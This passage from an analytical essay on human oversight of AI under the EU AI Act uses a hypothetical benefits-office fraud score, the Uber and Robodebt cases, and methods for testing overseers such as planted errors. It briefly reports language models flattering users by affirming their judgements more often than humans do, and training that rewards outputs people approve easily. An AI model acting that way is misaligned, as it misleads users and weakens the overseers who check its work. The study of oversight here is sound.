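This is a worrying result, because the doctors were very experienced and a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the study compared two periods, and something other than AI may have changed between them. For example, the centres performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt and looked less carefully when there wasn't one, which would be a problem of attention and perhaps easier to reverse. The study also didn't test oversight, because it didn't measure how well the doctors caught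 the AI's mistakes.

The other study, by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), concerns an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to do part of their work. How much skill they had lost became clear only when the firm stopped using the software. This study fits the argument better because the software had taken over a task. But a single case can't show how common such losses are or how quickly they happen.

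Mitchell and colleagues collect much more evidence, but most of it is less direct. They cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, and reports from software developers who feel distant from the code they have to review. Neither shows that someone who used to catch errors has stopped catching them.

Automation can also increase the expertise that a job requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises work by the economists Autor and Thompson, who find that the effect depends on whether the machine takes over the most or the least expert tasks. If the city let its system pay the simplest claims, the caseworker would spend more of her week on difficult ones and might become better at them. But Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and in this case a new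 caseworker would have no simple claims to learn from.

If skill does decline, the effect on oversight could be large and hard to see. When the caseworker reviewed only the 120 claims with high scores, her 52 overrides cut the errors among them from 80 to 36. If her sensitivity (d') halved over some years while her false-alarm rate stayed at 10 per cent, she would clear about 24 honest claimants and 4 fraudulent ones, leaving 60 errors. Her review would still be better than none, but her overrides would fall to 28, and the city could easily take that fall as a sign that the system had improved.

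The provider could draw the same wrong conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise a feedback loop in which a company trains its AI on people's approvals. As overseers get tired or lose skill, they approve more bad outputs, and training then favours outputs that people approve easily. If the company retrained the fraud-scoring system on the caseworker's referrals, each honest claimant she wrongly referred could count as confirmation that the score was right. The city could prevent this by using the results of investigations as training data instead.

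### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer may become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she barely controlled. In a well-known case from March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The EDPS reports that investigators found the driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

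According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Uber car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, and the software determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour. It relied on the driver to brake, but the system wasn't designed to alert her. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

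The driver only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. She had a working brake and chose to look at her phone, so she deserves some of the blame, unlike a caseworker whose "reject" button does nothing. But Uber gave one person a long and mostly uneventful watch, the kind of task Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as beyond human ability. The EDPS notes that the investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Both the driver and the company contributed to the death, but only the driver received a criminal penalty.

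The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, had much less control. According to Crootof and colleagues, investigators found that the company had misled the regulator about its automated flight-control software, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it adequately. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took actions that uncovered the reactor core after their instruments showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that the law should avoid making her a scapegoat.

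None of these accidents is good evidence that watching destroys skill. The Uber driver presumably still knew how to drive, and the 737 MAX pilots had never received the information they needed. The replacement argument adds another way blame can be unfair. If the caseworker refers an honest man because she no longer recognises an ordinary change of address, the city could blame her for lacking a skill it had stopped letting her practise.

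### Where the argument doesn't apply

Some AI systems do work that nobody did before. No caseworker ever compared each new claim with every claim from the past ten years, so a system that does this hasn't taken a skill away from anyone. It may still be hard to oversee, because nobody had the skill to check such a comparison by hand, and more practice at deciding claims would do little to teach it.

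Many managers oversee work that they no longer do, and some have never done it. Similarly, *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that an overseer may be trained to detect AI failures without being an expert in the task, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes such "oversight experts" from experts in the subject. Jones describes a 2005 chess tournament that two American amateurs won with the help of computers, ahead of a supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. The amateurs knew less about chess strategy than the grandmasters but were much better at working with their computers.

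The amateurs still played chess, though, and soon found out whether a game had gone well. A manager, unlike the caseworker, also supervises people, who can explain a strange case and may admit when they are unsure. The EDPS points out that an automated system may have no way to hand over a case it can't deal with. The comparison with managers therefore works better for an overseer who looks for patterns across thousands of decisions than for one who has to decide whether one sick man is telling the truth. For an overseer looking for patterns, statistical training probably matters more than years of casework.

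### Can practice preserve the skill?

Airlines face the same problem and keep their pilots in practice. The World Economic Forum piece recommends that other professions copy the requirement for pilots to fly regularly without the autopilot, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do their underlying task regularly without AI. Bainbridge had already suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Some operators might welcome the manual control. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

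For the benefits office, this could mean hiding the score for one claim in ten, so that the caseworker decides 100 claims a month by herself. New staff might need to decide every claim without the score for their first several months. This seems a good answer to the fifth step of the argument, because it restores the practice that caseworkers lost when the machine was introduced. It would work best if the caseworker also learned how those claims turned out, since Bainbridge thought that useful knowledge develops only with feedback.

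But practice does more to maintain skill than to maintain attention. The World Economic Forum piece cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55 per cent when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information they needed to catch the mistake. Simulators also can't prepare people for faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that happen within seconds. She concluded that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to remedies such as training and procedures, which can themselves make a problem worse.

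A simpler solution might be to use AI only as support, so that people go on doing the work. If the caseworker judged each claim before she saw the score, as the German radiologists did with their mammograms, she would keep practising and would not have been replaced. People might also learn how far to trust AI advice, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reject that comparison, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Their objection is persuasive for agents, but a fraud score is more like a search result, so it is more reasonable to hope that people in the benefits office will adapt.

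The colonoscopy study is a problem for this solution. Doctors in Poland still carried out every examination themselves, with AI only as support, yet after it was introduced they found fewer adenomas than before when they worked without it. If AI caused the fall, people can become worse at a task without being replaced. The timing of the AI's help may matter. The colonoscopy system marked polyps while the doctor was still searching, so the doctor could come to depend on it for part of the search. A caseworker who sees a score only after she has decided would still get all of the practice, though the study can't show whether that would be enough to maintain her skill.

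### What survives

The argument does not show that human oversight is impossible, or that the city should go back to deciding every claim by hand. If caseworkers used to make 100 errors in 1,000 claims and the system makes 50, claimants as a group are better off even if nobody checks the system's decisions well. The city's only mistake would be to count on the caseworker to keep catching as many of those 50 errors as she did in her first year.

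The caseworker's oversight will probably get worse over time if checking a claim takes skill that people gain by deciding claims, she no longer decides them, and the city has put nothing in place of that practice. The decline may be slow while staff who remember the old work are still there, then become serious when they retire. It would be sensible to read the AI Act's requirement of competence as a duty to keep overseers competent, not just to appoint people who once were. That would cost money, because the system was supposed to save the hours she spends deciding claims without it. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated industrial plants, which rarely need anyone to step in, may have to spend the most on training people to do so.

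## What does it mean to organise oversight socio-technically?

Regular practice won't be enough if the caseworker has too many files to read. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to read a claim properly. The benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month, so reading them all takes 250 hours, but one person works only about 150. Even if she did nothing else, she would have nine minutes for each file. A clearer screen or another training course wouldn't solve this, because the office has too few staff.

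Organising oversight socio-technically means treating people, technology and organisation as one arrangement whose parts affect each other. The city has to design the caseworker's hours, targets and powers along with the software. It also has to watch for changes that cancel each other out. If a better screen let her read files faster but her manager then gave her more of them, she might catch no more errors than before.

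The AI Act already covers some of this. In a chapter that Leiden University (2026) summarises, Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues have developed a framework for designing the whole arrangement. It separates the work that people do with an AI system, which they call the task layer, from the work of overseeing it, the oversight layer. Each layer has its own task, technology, people and organisation. In the benefits office they might look like this:

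| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide 1,000 claims a month | Find wrong scores and unfair patterns |
| Technology | The fraud-scoring system | A log of overrides, and an alert when one district's scores jump |
| People | The caseworker | The caseworker for single claims, a team leader for patterns |
| Organisation | Payment deadlines, number of staff | Time set aside for review, rules on who can suspend the system |

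The caseworker appears in both columns because the framework describes roles, and one person can hold several. The city also has to decide what it wants from oversight. The least demanding aim is for people to take over when the system fails. A harder aim is for them to detect and correct its errors, and the hardest is for people and the system together to do better than either would alone.

Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three levels of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when the caseworker pays a claim that scored 85. At the systemic level, overseers look for problems across many cases and change the software, the training or the way people work. At the compliance level, they enforce laws and contracts. Overseers at every level monitor what is happening, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and monitor the effects. They can also pass a problem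 to another level. The caseworker can clear a man whose two addresses raised his score, but only someone at the systemic level can have the company change how the software treats addresses.

The framework comes with a template that lists questions about each layer and each step. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and then scores the applicants, so poor sound can lower someone's score, especially if English isn't their first language. The hiring manager therefore has a tool that warns her when the transcription is unreliable. The warning gives her a reason to ignore a particular score, which she could not have got from the score alone. Because the framework's designers completed the templates themselves, the exercise shows that the questions can expose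 gaps on paper, but not that using them reduces harm.

### From one missed bleed to a suspended tool

In the head-scan example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain. The tool marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a bleed and moves worrying scans up the radiologists' queue. The roles and steps below come from Gaube and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

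One night the tool misses a small bleed and leaves the scan low in the queue. The radiologist who eventually reads it sees the bleed and judges that the patient is in danger. She disregards the tool, records the bleed in her report and alerts the neurosurgeons. She has gone through the whole loop for one patient, but she couldn't prevent the delay, and the tool may miss the next bleed too. So she also reports the discrepancy.

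A clinical safety officer reviews these reports every month. Suppose the usual number of missed bleeds is three a month, and this month there are five. The officer shouldn't conclude much from this, because if misses occur independently at a steady rate, chance alone will produce five or more in nearly 20% of months. Nine would be much more worrying, since chance would produce nine or more in fewer than 0.5% of months. If seven of the nine scans came from a newly installed scanner, that scanner would be a likely cause. Gaube and colleagues list differences between scanners as one of the weaknesses of such tools.

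The officer takes the pattern to the hospital's radiology governance committee, which can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. If that isn't enough, the clinical lead suspends it for the affected diagnoses, informs the digital health team and reports the fault to the vendor. A regulator, which may have heard of the same fault from other hospitals, can require the vendor to retrain the tool or can withdraw its certification. Once the tool is suspended, the radiologists have to find urgent scans without it, so the clinical lead must check that patients aren't waiting longer.

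The process can break down at any of these steps. A busy radiologist may correct her own report without recording the discrepancy. An accuracy figure for the whole hospital may hide a fault in scans from one machine, and staff may come to see the misses as normal. If both the tool and the radiologist miss a bleed, nobody will report it unless the patient gets worse.

### Colleagues, developers and claimants

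Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and a machine. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through social interaction. On this account, an overseer's skill isn't fixed and depends partly on talking to other people, which a chart of roles doesn't show.

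Relationships between professionals may weaken when a system's output seems certain. A caseworker who used to ask a colleague about a strange claim may now look at the score instead. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. The finding applies more to chatbots than to fraud scores, because a fraud score doesn't comment on the user's judgement.

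Professionals also need ties with developers. Banks says developers should study how people work as well as consult individual experts. A developer who spent a week in the benefits office might learn why having two addresses is weak evidence of fraud. Caseworkers could also help the company correct its data.

The other group in her account is the people a system affects, who often know things that nobody else does. In the insulin example from Gaube and colleagues, the patient is the real-time overseer and may feel symptoms that don't match the glucose sensor's reading. A benefits claimant has no such control over the fraud-scoring system, but he knows the facts of his own life, such as when he moved house.

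Banks offers an argument but does not measure whether closer ties lead people to catch more errors. Friendly colleagues could also become reluctant to correct each other. Banks recognises that disagreement is important, and wants professionals to maintain their relationships, especially when these involve conflict.

### Building distrust into the institution

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies have long faced the same problem with officials, and they use elections, courts and the separation of powers so that citizens don't have to rely on every official being good. Laux derives six principles for oversight from this tradition:

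- **Justification:** a public body explains why its overseers are fit for the job, with evidence from tests where possible.
- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less.
- **Limited powers:** separate institutions check each other.
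- **Accountability:** people can appeal, complain or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Laux expects each principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but is less sure that each will improve competence. Rotation, for example, could remove auditors just as they come to understand a system.

The benefit of collective decisions depends heavily on the voting rule. In the earlier example of medical eligibility, a caseworker who rejected 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones raised the number of errors from 50 to 115. If two caseworkers with the same rates judged each answer independently, and either could reject it alone, there would be about 189 errors. If rejection required both to agree, there would be about 42. Three caseworkers voting by majority would leave about 44.

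Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgement, and suggests adding a third to the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches. The calculation is more favourable to pairs because, when both people must agree to overturn the system's answer, the system in effect has the third vote. But real caseworkers read the same file and see the same output, so they will often make the same mistakes and the gain will be smaller than calculated. In the biometric check, by contrast, either person can block a match, which makes sense if arresting the wrong person is worse than missing a correct match.

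### How managers defeated review in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little formal review can achieve when managers have strong reasons to ignore it. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services used automated "income averaging", which is simple arithmetic rather than AI, to reclaim supposed overpayments of benefits. Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first six months of the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits. Averaging spreads the annual income on her tax record over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a summary of the official inquiry's report, describes the method as inaccurate and contrary to social security law.

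Compliance officers used to be involved in these cases, but under Robodebt most cases were supposed to run entirely online. The software used averages unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted. A passage from the inquiry's report, reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, describes this as critical to achieving the predicted savings. According to Information Age, the aim was to carry out as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually did in a year. Putting officers back in charge of each case would have removed much of the financial reason for the scheme.

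Karen Harfield, a general manager at the department, knew by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended. The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports her evidence that senior staff resisted changing the scheme because government budget targets required more interventions.

It is less clear whether individual officers had quotas. The EDPS says targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, but a department spokesman quoted in YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* denies that staff on income reviews had to meet weekly targets. In the same article, a former officer describes failing quality checks for being too empathetic and letting calls go on too long. Such checks can discourage careful review even without a quota.

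Some staff did object. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Other public servants told the inquiry that they felt silenced, and some left. The news agency AAP reports later findings that intimidating leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise issues. Some superiors gave junior staff unsustainable workloads and then deflected accountability.

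Review from outside the department did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviews government decisions, found that the department could not legally enforce robodebts. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read this finding, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department continued to use averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. The scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The New Daily (2024) reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides and that the government agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation.

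More careful reviewers could have spared some people a debt. But the method was unlawful, so someone with authority over the whole scheme had to stop it. The people with that authority were also responsible for delivering savings.

### What an organisation can do

The most basic measure is to set a minimum time per case and hire enough people to keep to it. Overseers should also monitor workload. In the air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, supervisors watch how busy each controller is and can split a crowded sector of airspace between controllers. The benefits office could do something similar. If the number of high scores rose from 120 to 240 and each needed half an hour, the review would take 120 hours instead of 60, and the team leader should be able to bring in a colleague or slow the flow of claims.

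Overriding the system also shouldn't be harder or riskier for the caseworker than agreeing with it. If the city asks for a written reason for an override, it should ask for one for a referral too. It should judge her on whether a sample of her decisions was right, and let her report problems to someone other than the manager responsible for the savings. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that frontline staff have open processes for giving feedback and that managers be required to review it. It also recommends that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs, where they would see the problems themselves.

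Training should fit the role. The caseworker needs practice at judging claims, and the team leader needs to recognise when a cluster of errors is more than chance. A weekly meeting in working hours to discuss difficult claims would be a cheap way to maintain the relationships that Banks considers essential.

An escalation route should specify in advance what triggers it, who must respond and by when. For example, if three caseworkers report the same fault in a week, the team leader could have two working days to investigate, and the head of the office would then have to suspend the system or record why not. The route should also cover changes in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", is about cancelled benefit payments in Australia.

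Suspension also has to be possible in practice, which Gaube and colleagues call the feasibility of an intervention. Deciding every claim by hand takes 250 hours a month. If the city has dismissed the staff who did this work, the head of the office can suspend the system only by leaving sick people without money.

Claimants need a way to contest the result. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong to the same system as monitoring and intervention, because people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them. The city's letter to the man who moved house should tell him that the city used a fraud score, that his two addresses were the problem and how to reply. A caseworker who hasn't seen the score should then look at his evidence. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommends that staff not recover a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows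 them to. The equivalent for the benefits office would be to keep paying him during the dispute.

The office should also learn from each successful challenge. The Commission wants the Australian authorities to identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. In the benefits office, if eight of ten successful challenges involved a change of address, the team leader would know what to ask the company to fix. But the city can't use complaints as its only check, because they are a biased sample. People who are very ill may never challenge a refusal, and people whose fraud goes undetected won't report that their scores were too low.

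The case for these measures rests mainly on past failures, since neither Gaube and colleagues nor Laux tested them on working overseers. Most of them require few resources to try, though, apart from the extra staff time.

### Responsibility, cost and enforcement

Spreading oversight across many people can leave nobody responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they filled in the template for hiring, where two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. Suppose a technician who knows the decision is hers would stop a failing system nine times in ten. If two people share the decision, and each acts only six times in ten because the other might, the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent, so adding an overseer has made the system less safe. The city can reduce this risk by naming one person for each decision, including the decision to suspend the system. Dated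 records of who reported a fault, and to whom, would also help keep the caseworker from becoming a moral crumple zone.

Good oversight may also take up the staff time that the system was bought to save. Before the city bought it, staff spent 250 hours a month on claims. Suppose the caseworker now spends half an hour on each of the 120 claims with high scores, which takes 60 hours, and 25 hours deciding 100 claims without seeing the score, to keep in practice. Meetings, checks for patterns and challenges from claimants take another 40 hours. The total is 125 hours, so the city saves half the staff time but still has to pay for the software. It saves this time only because most claims with low scores go through without a person reading them. If the city insists that the caseworker read all 1,000 files properly, it saves no time.

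The objection is therefore right about some systems, but it is a reason to doubt the saving, not to cut back on oversight. Australia's government counted on savings from Robodebt without allowing for the cost of errors, and the eventual settlement was more than twice what it had wrongfully recovered.

Enforcement is harder, because "socio-technical" can cover almost anything about a workplace. A regulator can't fine a city because its caseworkers don't talk to each other, but it could ask how many minutes caseworkers have for each file, who can suspend the system and how long managers take to answer their reports. The AI Act's requirement to give overseers the necessary support seems broad enough to justify such questions. Gaube and colleagues accept that the legal requirements are difficult to turn into criteria that someone can check.

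An office could have good answers to all these questions and still ignore its overseers. Australia had internal reviews, a tribunal and an ombudsman throughout Robodebt. A regulator might learn more by asking for an example of a time when an overseer's report led the office to change or suspend the system. An office that has just started using a system may not have an example yet, so this question is more useful after a year or two.

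## How can oversight be tested, and when is it impossible?

A benefits office that has just bought a fraud-scoring system has no record of overseers' reports leading to changes, so a regulator needs another way to find out whether the office's oversight works. An auditor can check whether the right arrangements exist, or researchers can measure how many errors the overseers catch. Measurement is more informative, but it often takes more cases than an office can easily supply. Some systems also run in ways that make effective oversight impossible.

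### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with experiments in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). For a checklist, an auditor turns the requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act into items to tick off, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

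A checklist takes little effort and can be enough to show that oversight has failed. If the "reject" button does nothing, the city doesn't need an experiment. But the city could tick every item and still have a caseworker who refers honest people to the investigator. Adding items doesn't necessarily help. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist could include endless details, such as an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and someone would still have to know which details make overseers better.

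Experiments can supply that knowledge, but they can be slow and laborious. Suppose the city wants to know whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes if the screen hides the score until they have read the file. It expects 5 per cent of decisions to be wrong with the score visible and 4 per cent with it hidden. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 6,700 claims in each group, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. At 1,000 claims a month, this takes more than 13 months, and someone has to establish the right decision on every claim. The result may not apply to another office, or to the same office after the company updates the software or the staff change.

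Neither method can test how well an overseer prevents unfairness until the city has chosen a standard of fairness.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That condition seems too narrow, because bad oversight can still get a clear pass on a checklist. A better rule would require experiments wherever an undetected error could do serious harm.

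### The missing standards

With technical standards, each city might not have to work out for itself how to test oversight. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so a standard on oversight could largely determine what counts as "effective" in practice. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a Trustworthiness Framework, and the international bodies ISO and IEC were working on a draft called ISO/IEC CD 42105. Langer and colleagues expected both to guide the testing of oversight.

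Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find it worrying that lawmakers assumed oversight could work and left standards bodies to define it. Without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if it is audited afterwards and the organization explains why its choices were the best available. Small businesses, by contrast, may avoid a useful system because they can't tell what the law requires.

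A standard could set a minimum detection rate, but the right rate would depend on the use. Catching 80 per cent of errors might be enough for a tool that suggests which claims to read first, but far from enough for a drug pump.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

While the AI Act was still a proposal, some critics wanted it to require evidence that human oversight works. The policy brief *Human oversight done right* called for empirical tests, for every high-risk application, of whether human oversight can prevent harmful outcomes. It also recommended that Article 14 acknowledge that people often have difficulty judging an algorithm's recommendations. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposed making randomised trials part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. It argued that a system should not be used in its current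 form if a trial showed that oversight could not prevent its biases.

The adopted Act requires no such trials. The proposal has great merit because it would shift the burden of proof. At present a claimant or a regulator may have to show that the caseworker's review was a formality, whereas under the proposal someone would have to show beforehand that the review could work. The cost is a serious objection for small providers. A trial before sale would also show only that people can oversee the system, which is what Article 14 is about, and not that this caseworker does. The company would probably test the system on volunteers with plenty of time, and the city might then give its caseworker three minutes per file.

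The policy brief also recommends giving overseers feedback on past decisions so they can learn. This is sensible but may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy* examines whether overseers have reasons to do the job well. It proposes "incentive-based ethical stress testing", along with clear norms and a systematic account of what oversight can't do. One such test could put caseworkers under the pressures of a real office and measure whether they still catch errors. Suppose they catch 27 of 30 serious errors in an ordinary week, and 18 of 30 in a week when the city pays a bonus for each file they close. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and it would show that the bonus is dangerous even though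 the caseworkers are competent. A trial without the bonus would not have revealed this. Robodebt's managers could have learned from a test of this kind only if they had wanted to know the result.

Testing oversight requires clear norms first. If the city hasn't decided whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment, it can't say whether a caseworker who becomes more lenient under pressure has passed or failed the test.

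### A test with planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing oversight with "canaries", which are known errors that an organisation plants in a system's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Testers then don't have to wait for the system to make mistakes. Catching many planted errors is stronger evidence that oversight works than catching a few.

Suppose the city wants evidence that its caseworker catches at least 90 per cent of errors. Let d be her chance of catching any one error, and assume that each detection is independent of the others. Her chance of catching all n planted errors is then dⁿ. If d were exactly 0.9, her chance of catching all of 29 would be

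0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

and if d were lower, her chance would be smaller still. So if she does catch all 29, the city can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that her detection rate is at least 90 per cent. With 28 errors the figure would be 0.052, which just misses the usual threshold.

Natural errors take much longer to collect when a system is accurate. The table shows how many errors the caseworker must catch without a miss, and how many ordinary cases would, on average, contain that many errors if the system erred once in 1,000 cases.

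| Detection rate supported, with 95% confidence | Errors she must catch, with none missed | Ordinary cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 |

At 1,000 claims a month, the city would need almost two and a half years to process 29,000 cases. Because errors arrive irregularly, it would need about 38,000 cases to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least 29 errors. It would also have to check every case independently to find the errors she missed.

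A perfect score on 29 errors is strong evidence, but failing the test proves much less. A caseworker who catches 95 per cent of errors on average will catch all 29 only about 23 per cent of the time, so most overseers this good would fail. If the city planted 46 errors instead, it could allow one miss and still draw the same conclusion from a pass.

The test also has to include correct outputs, to measure the overseer's false-alarm rate. In the medical-eligibility example, where 5 per cent of answers are wrong, an overseer who catches 90 per cent of the errors breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 4.7 per cent. If she accepted all 62 correct answers in a test, the city could be 95 per cent confident that her false-alarm rate was below that level.

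The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the errors are independent. If all 29 involve a change of address, a caseworker who understands changes of address will catch all of them, and the city will have learned only how she handles that kind of error. Planting varied errors gives better evidence, but the tester can plant only the kinds that someone has thought of. A high score therefore doesn't show that the caseworker would notice a new kind of error.

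### How people behave under test

If the city planted 29 errors among 100 answers in one afternoon, the caseworker would soon realise that something was wrong with the system and read every file closely. On an ordinary day she might see no errors and pay less attention. Her test score would then reflect more vigilance than she normally maintains.

The city could spread the planted errors over six months, at about five a month. If the system already makes 50 errors a month, this would barely change her experience. If it makes only one, errors would still become six times as common. A faster test is therefore less realistic, and this problem grows as the system improves. The city must also ensure that no planted error reaches a real claimant, for example by using invented claimants whose files look like everyone else's.

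Staff should know that the city plants errors, but not which errors are planted. Knowing this may make them more careful, which is an advantage if the programme is permanent, because the extra care becomes part of their normal work. If the city tests for only one month a year, the result mainly shows how staff work in that month.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers with planted errors, or canaries, is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge people's performance. A measure also tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. A caseworker whose pay depended on catching planted errors might learn what the invented files look like and watch for those. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed canary as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

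They also describe warning signs that are easier to check and need no planted errors. For example, a caseworker may spend less and less time on each file while approving as many as before, or she may stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. These signs suggest that something may have changed, but they don't measure how many errors she misses.

### When no test could be passed

Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They want organisations to ask whether supervision is possible at all in a given setting, since in some settings it is impossible however good the overseer is.

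The system may act before anyone can respond. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the driver to do. According to the investigators' findings, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* summarises, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but first warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a person takes to react. Nobody could have used that warning, though an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg and braked earlier. Manheim and Homewood give fuel injector pumps as an example of machinery that works too fast for human review. Engineers can make such pumps safe by setting strict limits in advance, because they know nearly everything a pump might encounter, but they can't do this for a system whose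 tasks and surroundings keep changing.

A slower system can still produce more than people can review. If c cases arrive per hour and a proper review takes t hours, reviewing every case requires at least c × t people working without a pause. At 6,000 cases an hour and 30 seconds per review, that is 50 people. Reviewing a random sample takes fewer people and can reveal a pattern of errors, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

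In other cases nobody knows the right answer in time to judge the overseer. A bank may learn only after ten years whether a borrower repays a mortgage, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A tester can still measure whether an overseer corrects a wrong date of birth in the defendant's record, but nobody can show in time that her overrides of the risk score make decisions better.

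Finally, the harm may come before the review. If the benefits office stops payments as soon as a claim scores 70 and the caseworker reads the file two weeks later, an honest claimant has already gone two weeks without money. The caseworker may correct every error and the city can repay the claimant, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

Organisations create many of these problems and can remove them. For example, the city could keep paying until the caseworker has read the file. But slowing a system down sometimes defeats its purpose, as with software that trades shares in milliseconds. Whether a city should then refuse to use the system is a separate question.

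### Which arrangements let a person change the result

An overseer may have plenty of time and still be unable to affect the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the theory of computation to make this precise. It models a system as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, ask an outside source (here, a person) a question, and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers send the program down different paths and those paths don't all lead to the same set of possible results. The person may also be able to halt the program, but halting doesn't count as a result.

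There are then three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the program finish or stop it | The caseworker can halt a referral but can't decide anything else |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, and the answer is the result | She sees the score and chooses payment or investigation |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries while the program is working | She tells the system that the claimant moved, it recalculates, and she corrects it again |

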